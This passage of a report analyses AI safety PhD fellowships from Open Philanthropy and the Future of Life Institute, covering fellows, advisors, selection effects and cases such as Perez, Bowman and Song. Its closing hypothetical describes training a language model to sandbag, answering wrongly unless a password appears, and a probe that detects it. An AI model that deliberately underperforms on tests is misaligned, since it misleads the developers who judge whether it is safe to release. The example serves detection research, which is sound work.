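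| 2019 | Max Simchowitz | Berkeley | Benjamin Recht, Michael Jordan | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri | Stanford | Stefano Ermon, Dan Jurafsky | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti | Stanford | Not named | Incoming | Unknown |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Anca Dragan | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2020 | Alex Tamkin | Stanford | Noah Goodman | Enrolled | Mainstream |
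| 2020 | Clare Lyle | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Marta Kwiatkowska | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2020 | Cody Coleman | Stanford | Matei Zaharia, Peter Bailis | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2020 | Dami Choi | Toronto | David Duvenaud, Chris Maddison | Enrolled | Doubtful |
| 2020 | Dan Hendrycks | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2020 | Ethan Perez | New York University | Kyunghyun Cho, Douwe Kiela | Enrolled | Mainstream |
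| 2020 | Frances Ding | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Moritz Hardt | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2020 | Leqi Liu | Carnegie Mellon | Zachary Lipton | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2020 | Peter Henderson | Stanford | Dan Jurafsky | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2020 | Stanislav Fort | Stanford | Surya Ganguli | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2021 | Collin Burns | Berkeley | Not named | Incoming | Unknown |
| 2021 | Jared Quincy Davis | Stanford | Not named | Enrolled | Unknown |
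| 2021 | Jesse Mu | Stanford | Noah Goodman | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2021 | Meena Jagadeesan | Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Michael Jordan, Jacob Steinhardt | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2021 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | MIT | Vikash Mansinghka, Joshua Tenenbaum | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2022 | Adam Gleave | Berkeley | Not named | Enrolled | Unknown |
| 2022 | Cassidy Laidlaw | Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
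| 2022 | Cynthia Chen* | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause | Incoming | Doubtful |
| 2022 | Daniel Kunin | Stanford | Surya Ganguli, Daniel Yamins | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2022 | Erik Jenner* | Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Incoming | Sympathetic |
| 2022 | Johannes Treutlein* | Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Incoming | Sympathetic |
| 2022 | Lauro Langosco | Cambridge | David Krueger | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
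| 2022 | Maksym Andriushchenko | EPFL, Lausanne | Nicolas Flammarion | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2022 | Qian Huang | Stanford | Jure Leskovec, Percy Liang | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2022 | Usman Anwar* | Cambridge | David Krueger | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2022 | Zhijing Jin* | Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich | Bernhard Schölkopf and three others | Enrolled | Doubtful |

Open Philanthropy did not name an advisor for Jenner or Treutlein, so this report uses the advisors named in the Future of Life Institute's biographies, *Erik Jenner* and *Johannes Treutlein*. Some advisors in the mainstream group may have a safety paper or grant that no profile mentions. Percy Liang would be the first to recheck, because his advisee Raghunathan's research on systems that withstand adversaries is close to several safety topics.

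These are the 12 fellows whom only the Future of Life Institute funded:

| Class | Fellow | University | Advisors | When selected | Advisor's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stephen Casper | MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2022 | Erik Jones | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2022 | Alexander Pan | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Incoming | Sympathetic |
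| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld | Carnegie Mellon | Not named | Enrolled | Unknown |
| 2023 | Kayo Yin | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Klein | Enrolled | Sympathetic |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey | Stanford | Tatsunori Hashimoto, Tengyu Ma | Unclear | Mainstream |
| 2024 | Angira Sharma | Oxford | Anisoara Calinescu, Philip Torr | Unclear | Doubtful |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain | Berkeley | Not found | Unclear | Unknown |
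| 2025 | Jared Moore | Stanford | Not found | Unclear | Unknown |
| 2026 | Yawen Duan | Oxford | Not named | Unclear | Unknown |
| 2026 | Lisa Thiergart | Oxford | Not found | Unclear | Unknown |
| 2026 | Joie Zhang | University of Washington | Not found | Incoming | Unknown |

The institute's biographies name Hadfield-Menell as Stephen Casper's advisor, and Steinhardt as an advisor of Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and Kayo Yin. The biography *Caspar Oesterheld* gives no advisor but describes Oesterheld as assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, so Oesterheld probably has a sympathetic advisor. Oddly, the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Angira Sharma* gives a leaving date of October 2024, the year of Sharma's fellowship class.

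### Universities

| University | Open Philanthropy | Buterin | Both, counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Stanford | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Oxford | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| MIT | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ETH Zurich | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cambridge | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 17 | 53 |

Jin, who belonged to two institutions, is in the "elsewhere" row.

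The awards had no geographic limits, yet the four most common universities account for 41 of the 53 fellows. A reviewer for the Buterin fellowship wrote in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential risk program* that most of the applications they saw were outstanding and came from "just a handful of universities". This is one reviewer's recollection of one round, but it suggests that the fellows were concentrated at a few universities partly because the applicants were.

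Thirteen of the 53 fellows had a sympathetic advisor, and ten of those thirteen were at Berkeley. Steinhardt advised or co-advised six fellows, more than any other professor. At Stanford, all ten fellows with a named advisor worked with mainstream professors. A student who wanted an advisor with a record in safety therefore had a strong reason to choose Berkeley, regardless of who funded the PhD.

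Several of the Berkeley fellows had both kinds of advisor. Milli, Ding and Jagadeesan all worked with Moritz Hardt, who studies the social effects of machine learning, alongside Dragan or Steinhardt. Hendrycks and Yin also had a second advisor for whom no safety record turned up. A sympathetic co-advisor may have made room for these students to do safety research while they worked with a mainstream professor, which is what a fellowship is supposed to do.

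### Who had already enrolled

Open Philanthropy described only four of the 29 fellows in the 2019, 2020 and 2022 classes as incoming students. Including the 2018 and 2021 classes, which add Janner and Burns, the total is six of 41. The other 35 included Gleave, who was in the fifth year of a PhD, and first-year students who already had advisors, such as Huang and Jagadeesan.

Even the incoming fellows may have chosen a university before they learned they had won the fellowship. Open Philanthropy dates its 2019 grant to May and its 2022 grant to April, close to or after 15 April, the usual American deadline for accepting PhD offers. It could have told the winners before it recorded the grants. All six had a university by the time it published their biographies.

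At least five of the 17 Buterin fellows were incoming PhD students: Chen, Jenner, Pan, Treutlein and Zhang. Zhang appears to have been incoming because the personal page *Joie Zhang* describes a final-year Princeton undergraduate. Six fellows were already enrolled. The status of the other six is unclear because the institute either gives no biography or wrote it at an unknown date.

Across both programmes, eight fellows had clearly not yet started a PhD when they won. These are the fellows whose first choice of university and advisor the money could most easily have changed. The advisors of only four are known. Jenner and Treutlein went to Russell, Pan went to Steinhardt, and Chen went to Krause, who is one of the doubtful cases. So neither list contains a clear example of a new student who used the award to join a mainstream advisor.

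Jenner had also worked with Russell's centre on reward learning before applying, so that match probably began before the fellowship. Jenner and Treutlein were two of the four new PhD students that CHAI (2022) introduced that August. The other two, Jakub Grudzien and Shreyas Kapur, appear on neither funder's list, so a student could join the centre without either award.

Luke Bailey comes closest to the student the fellowships were meant to help. Bailey did research at CHAI as an undergraduate, won the Buterin award in 2024, and works with two Stanford professors, both mainstream under the coding rule, on making AI models safer. But in *Luke Bailey*, Bailey also credits a Stanford Graduate Fellowship, which Stanford itself funds, so Bailey might well have had the same advisors without the Buterin award.

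### Comparing the two programmes

| Group | Fellows | Incoming | Sympathetic | Doubtful | Mainstream | No advisor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy 2018 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy 2019 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Philanthropy 2020 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Open Philanthropy 2021 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy 2022 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
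| All Open Philanthropy | 41 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| All Buterin | 17 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Both, counted once | 53 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 22 | 13 |

Among fellows whose advisor is known, nine of 34 Open Philanthropy fellows (26%) and seven of 11 Buterin fellows (64%) had a sympathetic one. Counting only fellows whose known advisors were all sympathetic lowers the shares to 15% and 55%. Counting the doubtful cases as sympathetic raises them to 38% and 91%. The gap remains in each case, but the Buterin share is based on 11 people. Most of the difference would disappear if every unknown Open Philanthropy advisor were sympathetic and every unknown Buterin advisor mainstream, but that is unlikely given Oesterheld's laboratory.

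Timing explains some of the gap. The Buterin programme began just as more professors were working openly on safety, which gave students more sympathetic advisors to choose from. Hadfield-Menell, for example, had been a PhD student only a few years earlier, and Krueger first received support from Open Philanthropy in 2021. Among Open Philanthropy fellows with a known advisor, four of the 24 from before 2022 had a sympathetic one, compared with five of the ten from 2022, though three of those five also held the Buterin award.

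The selection rules could explain the rest. Open Philanthropy funded any topic within AI, and its published terms required nothing of the advisor. It picked 30 people from more than 1,100 applications in the four classes through 2021. A Buterin fellow's advisor, by contrast, had to confirm support for existential safety research. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* states that a student with several advisors needed this confirmation from all of them. First-year students needed it from only one professor, since many had not yet settled on an advisor.

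Requiring an advisor's confirmation can raise the share of fellows with sympathetic advisors even if the fellowship doesn't affect whom students work with. Suppose 100 equally good students want to do safety research, and 25 of them have sympathetic advisors. If a funder ignores advisors and picks at random, about 25% of its fellows will have sympathetic advisors. Suppose a second funder requires the advisor's confirmation, and all 25 sympathetic advisors give it but only 15 of the 75 mainstream ones do. Of the 40 eligible students, 25 have sympathetic advisors, or 62.5%. The gap between 25% and 62.5% is very close to the real gap between the programmes, although no student in the example has changed advisor or university.

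One of the institute's rules should have favored students of mainstream advisors. Enrolled applicants had to explain how the award would let them continue or switch into safety research that nobody else would fund, which should be harder to show if their advisor already holds a safety grant. Yet Jones, Casper and Anwar were all described as existing students of sympathetic advisors when they won. Perhaps those advisors were short of money too, or the reviewers cared more about the research than about the need for funding. In the first round, 25 outside academics chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022).

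The institute may also have changed where new students applied. In its first round, it offered shortlisted applicants an information session about places in academia where they could work, according to an announcement at the time by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also tells applicants to look for a mentor in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a directory that includes more than 60 faculty members. Advice like this could draw students towards advisors sympathetic to AI safety, contrary to the hope that portable money would take them into mainstream laboratories.

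Using the directory to identify sympathetic advisors would give almost the same answer as the coding rule. It lists all five sympathetic professors and only one other advisor in the tables, Torr. But it does not give joining dates, and the institute invites professors to join if they want "free funding for grad students or postdocs" who work on existential safety. A professor might sign up because a student with a fellowship asked them to, which would make the student's influence look like a choice of an already interested advisor.

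The directory also includes former fellows. Every fellow becomes a member automatically, and Jin is listed as a professor at Toronto. Ilyas, from Open Philanthropy's 2019 class, is listed as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, another directory for prospective students, includes Ruth Fong of the 2018 class, now at Princeton. Because the fellowships may have helped put these people in the directories, using today's listings to judge the advisors of 2018 could confuse the programmes' effects with the conditions they started from.

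### What fellows have said about their choices

Fellows' own pages mention the awards mostly as acknowledgements. Bailey reports being "very fortunate" to have Hashimoto and Ma as advisors and names both sources of funding. Anwar, in *Usman Anwar*, names Krueger as supervisor and lists both fellowships in the same sentence. Neither says whether the funding and the choice of advisor were connected. Open Philanthropy had given Anwar a separate £5,000 grant for research with Krueger.

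None of the 53 fellows seems to have publicly credited a fellowship with a change of university or advisor. This is weak evidence that no such change happened, because academics use their home pages to thank funders and list papers, and few would write there that a fellowship let them work with a particular professor. Some fellows may have said so in private or in an interview that is hard to find.

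The institute probably has better testimony in its files. Every enrolled applicant, including those who didn't win the fellowship, had to write about what it would make possible. Those statements would show who planned to switch topic and who only wanted to continue. Applicants had a reason to exaggerate how much they needed the money, but the institute could compare what they wrote with what they did afterwards.

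Rejected finalists would be an especially useful comparison group, because those who narrowly missed an award probably resembled the winners in ability and interest in safety but had to find other funding. If finalists joined Steinhardt and Russell as often as fellows did, the money probably had little effect on that choice. If more fellows than finalists did safety research with mainstream advisors, the awards may have made it possible for them to join those labs. The comparison would have to treat incoming and enrolled students separately, since a third-year student at Stanford was likely to stay there with or without a fellowship.

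Like fellows, finalists had their application fees refunded and, in the first round, got the information session. Comparing the two groups would therefore isolate the effect of the fellowship money but miss any effect of the refunds and advice.

A single class is also too small for this comparison. Suppose five of eight fellows and two of eight finalists joined mainstream advisors. If the award had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The funders would need to pool several years, and neither seems to have published where its finalists went.

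## Have funded students drawn mainstream advisors into safety research?

Some funded students may have drawn mainstream advisors into safety research, but there seems to be no well-documented case among holders of the two main safety fellowships. Ethan Perez, an Open Philanthropy fellow, did safety research at New York University (NYU) under Kyunghyun Cho, who publicly dismissed fears of human extinction after Perez left. Sam Bowman, another NYU professor, moved into safety research but attributed this mainly to the rapid progress of language models. At Berkeley, Dawn Song became involved in AI safety after advising the fellow Dan Hendrycks, when many other AI professors were doing the same.

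### Paying students or paying professors

On the Effective Altruism Forum, anon-a proposed scholarships for AI safety students. One objection was that funders should instead pay professors and let them choose the best students. Anon-a replied that few things get a professor interested in a new topic as effectively as a PhD student who already cares about it. Anon-a gave no examples, and commenters discussed other parts of the proposal.

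Funded students could plausibly draw professors into safety research because a student can do much of the work needed to start on a new topic. The student reads the literature, finds a question that suits the laboratory's methods and spends a year finding out whether it is worth pursuing. The professor hears about the work every week and can judge the results before assigning anyone else to the topic. A professor who would never answer a call for safety proposals might still agree to supervise one good student whose salary comes from a fellowship.

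Paying professors has advantages too. They usually know better than a funder which applicants will make good researchers, and a large grant can pay for several students, a postdoctoral researcher and computing. The grant also commits the professor to the topic. An advisor can let a fellow work on safety for five years without ever researching it themselves, and the work may stop when the fellow graduates.

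This approach works only if a professor wants the grant, and a call for safety proposals will mostly attract people who already do safety research or something close to it. To reach professors who have never considered the subject, a funder first needs to get their attention.

Students may not always be good at interesting their advisors in safety research. In a forum comment on the page *Sam Bowman*, Bowman wrote that clumsy and arrogant presentations of the basic arguments increasingly put academics off discussing safety. The comment was about efforts to recruit established machine learning researchers, but a student could make the same mistake with an advisor. A student who produces a good result first may find it easier to interest an advisor.

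Funders can also support both students and faculty, as Open Philanthropy did at NYU. It spent an average of about $230,000 per fellow on its 2020 class, which included Perez. It also recommended $40,000 over three years for a project led by Bowman to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models, which means getting them to do what people intend. The grant went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers. The average fellowship cost nearly six times as much as the grant, but it paid for most of a PhD, while the grant would not have covered one student for a year at NYU. The amounts alone don't show which did more to increase safety research at the university.

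### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get established scientists to change direction. He used data from NIH, the American medical research funder, which sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites scientists to apply. The topics varied in how far they were from the scientists' own work, and even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of funding.

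According to the working paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of roughly $330,000 a year. Myers described such a move as qualitatively small. The published version's abstract keeps the conclusion but omits the dollar amount, so the figure is best treated as rough.

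A call's closeness to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's research summary *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity to a call has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So scientists whose earlier work was closer to the topic than most were still much less likely to apply than the closest matches. This supports the worry that safety grants for professors mainly reach those whose work is already close to safety.

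This also counts against the idea that a fellowship could pay an advisor to change direction. In the MIT example earlier, a fellowship saved the professor about $103,000 a year, around a tenth of the extra money in Myers's working paper. The comparison is loose, because biomedical laboratories have different costs from AI laboratories, and supervising one student on a new topic is a much smaller change than redirecting one's own research. But if fellows do change their advisors' interests, the saving is unlikely to be the main reason. The student's results, and years of conversation about them, seem more likely to matter.

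Myers did not measure this effect. The NIH calls offered money to scientists who would have to lead the new work themselves, whereas a fellow brings some of the knowledge the advisor lacks, which could make the change cheaper. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the additional cost.

Professors have good reason to be cautious about changing topics. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) found that researchers who moved further from their previous work had less success publishing and less impact on the market. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, including when an outside event such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed researchers out of old topics or drew them into new ones. The success of large language models was also such an event, so a professor who left an established topic in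 response could expect some loss even if the new topic was important.

Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes an analysis in which few scientists left their original focus, and those who did changed gradually and kept some favourite earlier topics. An advisor influenced by a fellow might therefore start with a safety question close to the laboratory's existing work, such as testing language models for dishonest answers. Looking only for abrupt changes of field would miss this shift, but attributing every paper on testing language models to the fellow would greatly overstate the fellow's influence.

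### Why a joint safety paper does not prove influence

A mainstream advisor may coauthor an AI safety paper with a fellow because the fellow persuaded them that the subject is important. But many advisors put their names on most of their students' papers, and the fellow may have had the idea and done nearly all the work. The advisor may also like the method for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a technique for training models on written criticism could interest someone who wants better summaries.

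Selection is another explanation. A fellow may have chosen the advisor because the advisor had expressed an interest in safety in conversation but not in print. This advisor would be classified as mainstream under the coding rule in the earlier tables. Their first joint paper would then look like a conversion, even though they worked together because the advisor was already interested in safety.

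Influence can also run from advisor to student. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) studied whether training under a mentor with patents made biomedical postdoctoral researchers more likely to patent their own work, or whether those who already wanted to patent had chosen such mentors.

The method depends on people choosing each other for only a few reasons. The scientists mostly matched with mentors on geography and scientific focus, and oral histories of their careers gave little sign that patenting had affected the choice. After Liu and colleagues adjusted statistically for how each pair had matched, scientists whose mentors held patents were still more likely to patent. Because the scientists had not chosen their mentors for patenting, Liu and colleagues could treat this result as evidence that the mentors had influenced them.

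The same reasoning is hard to apply to safety fellows, because an interest in safety may be what brought student and advisor together. It is hardest to apply to Buterin fellows, whose advisors must confirm that they support the student's safety research. Open Philanthropy's fellows are a better group to study. If one of them chose an advisor for the advisor's work on translation or computer vision, and the advisor later took up safety, selection would be a less convincing explanation. The study also measured what mentors passed on to trainees, so it provides no direct evidence of how often a student changes a professor's interests.

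A third explanation is that fellows and advisors responded to the same events. Language models improved quickly after 2020, and many researchers who read the same papers and tried the same systems became more worried about advanced AI. Public debate and new grants came in the same years. A fellow and an advisor could both have moved towards safety in 2022 without either persuading the other.

To make a convincing case for influence, one would need several kinds of evidence about the same advisor:

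- The advisor's publications, talks and grant applications from before the fellow arrived, to check that the interest was new.
- Later safety papers on which the fellow was not an author, since these are harder to explain as help for one student.
- New students or grants for safety research, especially after the fellow left, because they cost the advisor time and the chance to do something else.
- The advisor's own account of what changed their mind, preferably from an interview in which they could also name other causes.

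Even all four would not rule out shared events as an explanation, so a study would also need to compare these advisors with similar professors who had no fellow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8 of 20 mainstream advisors published safety research within five years of taking a fellow, and 6 of 20 similar professors without fellows did so over the same years. The fellows would account for at most about two of the eight, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly three-quarters of the time. The comparison would still tend to exaggerate the fellows' influence, because professors who accept a safety fellow are probably already more open to the subject.

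Looking only at advisors would also miss some influence, because a student can affect other people. A philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, has said that conversations with a fifth-year student there led them to work on AI safety, which they would not otherwise have taken seriously as a research area. A similar statement from an advisor would be useful evidence.

Many mainstream advisors had funded students whose research had little to do with safety. Open Philanthropy's 2020 class included seven fellows with mainstream advisors. The class page says that Cody Coleman worked on making machine learning cheaper, Clare Lyle on the theory of how models generalise, and Stanislav Fort on topics that included applications to physics and astronomy. Perez's work on answering questions that people cannot answer and Leqi Liu's on inferring human preferences from behaviour come closest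 to safety. The other five may still have discussed safety with their advisors, but their listed topics gave the advisors little reason to take up safety research.

### Ethan Perez and Kyunghyun Cho

Perez was interested in safety before starting a PhD. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, Perez came across the organisation's career advice as an undergraduate, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and became interested in a proposed safety technique called debate. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who wins, which might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. This interest led Perez to an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, before the PhD at NYU. 80,000 Hours has an interest in stories about its own influence, but given this order of events, Perez is unlikely to have picked up the topic from an NYU advisor.

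Perez's advisors were Cho and Douwe Kiela, who worked at Facebook AI Research. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy funded the PhD, according to FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez*. Open Philanthropy's award came after Perez had joined both advisors, so it did not affect the choice of advisors. The award may have made staying on the topic easier, but Perez had other funding too.

While at NYU, Ethan Perez wrote in a statement for the Future of Life Institute that a mismatch between what an AI system learns to pursue and what people care about could lead to existential catastrophe. He said he aimed to train AI to tell people new and true things about the world, whereas existing systems tended to imitate what people say. 80,000 Hours describes his resulting thesis as being about fixing undesirable behaviour in language models. So at least one funded student did safety research under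 mainstream advisors.

Cho even co-authored some of it, including *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), which FAR.AI lists under alignment. In the paper's method, people write comments on a model's output, and the model learns from improved versions. In tests on summarising text, this did better than training on human-written summaries. A professor could value that result without worrying about advanced AI.

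Cho's public comments suggest that this is roughly what happened. VentureBeat interviewed Cho in 2023, after Perez had left for the AI company Anthropic, for *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*. Cho was disappointed that US Senate hearings had produced few concrete proposals on AI's current harms, and complained that there was too little discussion of how to increase its benefits. Techzine's *Prominent researcher downplays AI fears* summarises Cho's view as preferring to focus on the dangers and benefits of present applications over long-term risk.

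Cho also had concerns about Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time and has close ties to Open Philanthropy. Advising an Open Philanthropy fellow for several years had evidently not made Cho sympathetic to the wider project, although Cho may have thought highly of Perez and the research.

An interview about extinction doesn't cover a professor's whole research agenda, and Cho may have become more interested in particular alignment methods. But there seems to be no sign that Cho later recruited students or sought grants to reduce risks from advanced AI. Among the cases with public evidence, this is the clearest example of an advisor who supported a fellow's safety research without adopting the fellow's reasons for it.

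There is less evidence about Kiela. Bowman recalls that Kiela led Dynabench, a platform on which people try to write examples that fool a language model. Finding a model's failures can be useful for safety, but many researchers do it just to build better systems. No public source seems to connect Kiela's interest in finding these failures to Perez.

### Sam Bowman's move into alignment

Bowman worked on language models at NYU while Perez was a student there, started an alignment research group in 2022 and worked with Perez on safety. This could fit the pattern of a student drawing an advisor into safety research, but Perez's profiles do not list Bowman as an advisor, and Bowman did not mention students when explaining the new group.

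Bowman announced the group in a post on an NYU site, where he gave the pace of progress as the main reason for concern. Language models had reached human scores on most of the benchmarks researchers considered credible in 2018 or 2019, and had gained abilities nobody had designed. Bowman thought another decade or so at this rate could plausibly produce systems that use language, reason and plan in human-like ways, but that people don't understand well enough to supervise.

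Bowman was unusually well placed to notice this, having helped create some of the field's main tests of language understanding. In a podcast interview with a former PhD advisor (Potts, 2023), Bowman recalls hoping that one benchmark, GLUE, would leave room for long, gradual improvement, but much of the progress came quickly. This experience may have contributed to Bowman's move into alignment, an inference that fits the reasons given in the post.

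The post also describes how Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, inspired Bowman to donate to causes unrelated to AI. This put Bowman in touch with people in Effective Altruism, who talked more than most about the long-term course of technology and brought some of the ideas to Bowman's attention. Bowman was also on sabbatical at Anthropic when the group began. If someone influenced the change, these contacts would explain it at least as well as a student would.

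A statement by Bowman on the Future of Life Institute's website mentions potentially catastrophic accidents and offers to co-advise students interested in such risks. It gives Bowman's title as assistant professor, so it probably predates the promotion to associate professor, which came before the group's announcement. Students who approached Bowman after reading the offer would be cases of selection, since they chose an advisor who was already open to safety work. The statement doesn't show what Bowman thought when Perez first arrived at NYU.

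Perez and Bowman worked together on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger. It began as an internal project with a few NYU collaborators. The paper on the results reported 11 examples from 99 submissions. According to Potts, Bowman said that he helped and Perez led the project. This shows that a former student could lead a safety project with a professor on the team. But the competition ran in the same year that Bowman founded the alignment group, and it is unclear from the joint paper whether Perez increased Bowman's interest in safety or Bowman was already interested.

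Elsewhere in the interview, Bowman readily credits others. Bowman says that one of two PhD advisors had the idea for an influential dataset, names the colleagues who led later projects and recalls the guest lecture that prompted a switch from studying the sounds of language to working on language technology. Bowman would probably also have mentioned a student who had changed Bowman's mind about AI risk if the question had come up. But Potts asked what alignment meant and what the group planned to do, not how Bowman had become interested in it. The post and the interview therefore give no evidence that students influenced Bowman, but they cannot rule it out. About a dozen researchers, including PhD students, had joined the group by the time it launched, and some of them may have encouraged Bowman to start it.

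It is no clearer that funding for Bowman caused the move into alignment research. On an NYU page, Bowman lists new funding for data collection from the National Science Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy, and the announcement of the group encouraged other researchers to seek support from Open Philanthropy. The grants presumably let the group do more, but Bowman would still have needed some interest in alignment before asking for money to study it, and gives reasons for the move unrelated to funding.

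The group's later history complicates the argument that funding professors has a more lasting effect than funding students. Perez joined Anthropic in 2022, and Bowman began a research leave there the same year and stopped accepting new students at NYU. According to Bowman's current home page, Bowman led the alignment group from 2022 to 2024 and the leave is long-term. A funder that had paid either of them to build up safety research at NYU would have seen that person go to Anthropic.

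However, the group survived. In July 2026, NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had given it $25,000 for research on language models and longer-term risks. The announcement names He He and Mengye Ren as leaders alongside Bowman, despite the dates on Bowman's page. So two other professors were helping to run a safety group four years after it began. It would be worth asking them whether students, Bowman or the technology itself drew them in.

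### Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song

Hendrycks was in the second year of a PhD at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy chose its 2020 class. The funder described his research as identifying the components of safe AI, including testing how well a model's behaviour matched human values. His topic was closer to safety than most fellows' topics, but Steinhardt, one of his advisors, was already known for safety research. Selection would therefore explain their shared interest, and their joint work gives no reason to think that Hendrycks brought Steinhardt to the subject.

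Song is the more informative advisor because the coding rule identified no earlier record of safety research. Song was known for research on computer security, including attacks on machine learning systems. In 2024, Song and 24 co-authors published an article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. Hendrycks was not a co-author. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a tutorial at a major machine learning conference, also appears to list Song as a member of the panel on alignment.

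Unlike Cho's case, Song's includes later work on AI risk without the fellow, which is consistent with the fellow having influenced Song. But some of the *Science* article's prominent authors, including Steinhardt's Berkeley colleagues Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had come to the subject by other routes, and the article appeared after language models had made AI risk a common topic among computer scientists. Song's security research was also already close to safety, since both fields study how systems fail under deliberate attack. Moving from one to the other would be the kind of gradual change that researchers usually make.

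Steinhardt's role as co-advisor makes Hendrycks's effect on Song even harder to isolate. If Song learned about safety while co-advising Hendrycks, some of the influence may have come from Steinhardt. The arrangement could also have worked well because Steinhardt knew the safety literature, so Song didn't have to. To separate these explanations, someone would need to ask Song when the interest in safety began, and whether the earliest safety projects after Hendrycks came from Song, new students or colleagues.

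## What can funding not fix when an advisor has no interest in safety?

A fellowship pays for the student's time but does not give the advisor more time, knowledge of AI safety or a reason to care about it. An uninterested advisor can still supervise a safety PhD well if they do good research and let the student choose the topic, but the student then has to find somebody else who can judge whether the work matters for safety. Co-advisors, outside mentors and short research fellowships can help, though most have no say in whether the student graduates. Nobody seems to have measured how safety students fare under different kinds of advisor, so the evidence is mostly advice and recollection from people who have done AI PhDs.

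### What a student still needs

Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, says most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which comes to about 130 hours over five years. Gleave, who held Open Philanthropy's fellowship at Berkeley, thinks written comments every three months are unlikely to be enough.

Students spend much of that time finding out which of their ideas are good. Testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced researcher can often tell at once how promising it is. A student who learned only from finished projects might get ten lessons in five years. One who brought an idea to every meeting would get more than a hundred, if the advisor knew enough about the subject to judge the ideas.

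The advisor also chooses the student's colleagues. In November 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, held a discussion with four PhD students working on safety. One of them, Lewis Hammond, said that when a professor is busy or famous, postdocs may do most of the supervision. Hammond regretted not talking to the other lab members before joining.

Access to computing also depends on the advisor, because the fellowship's research money buys little of it and the advisor usually decides who can use the laboratory's machines. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student who quit a safety PhD in Germany recalls regularly dropping ideas that seemed to need too much computing. The writer considered this only a medium-sized problem, since academics can often show that a method works on a model with about seven billion parameters. But someone with a larger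 budget must then like the result enough to try it at full scale, which is more likely if the advisor knows people at the leading companies.

Some shortages are also beyond the advisor's control. Rachel Freedman, another of the four students, said Berkeley had too few desks for a while and no usable Wi-Fi for most of that semester.

Funding also does not remove an advisor's influence over whether the student gets the degree. In the United States, the advisor normally chairs the committee that approves the thesis. In Britain, examiners other than the supervisor make the decision, but a student would be unwise to submit against the supervisor's advice.

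Finally, students need recommendation letters for almost every later job or fellowship. A good letter can describe things that don't appear on a CV. Freedman came to AI without a technical degree and asked a thesis advisor to mention the technical subjects she had studied independently. An advisor who approves a safety thesis without following the work can honestly write only that the student seems able and works hard.

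### One project under three advisors

Suppose a student wants to detect when a language model deliberately does badly on a test. This matters because developers use tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The student trains an open model with seven billion parameters to give wrong answers unless the question contains a password. The student then trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to recognise deliberately wrong answers. In this invented example, the probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of all other answers.

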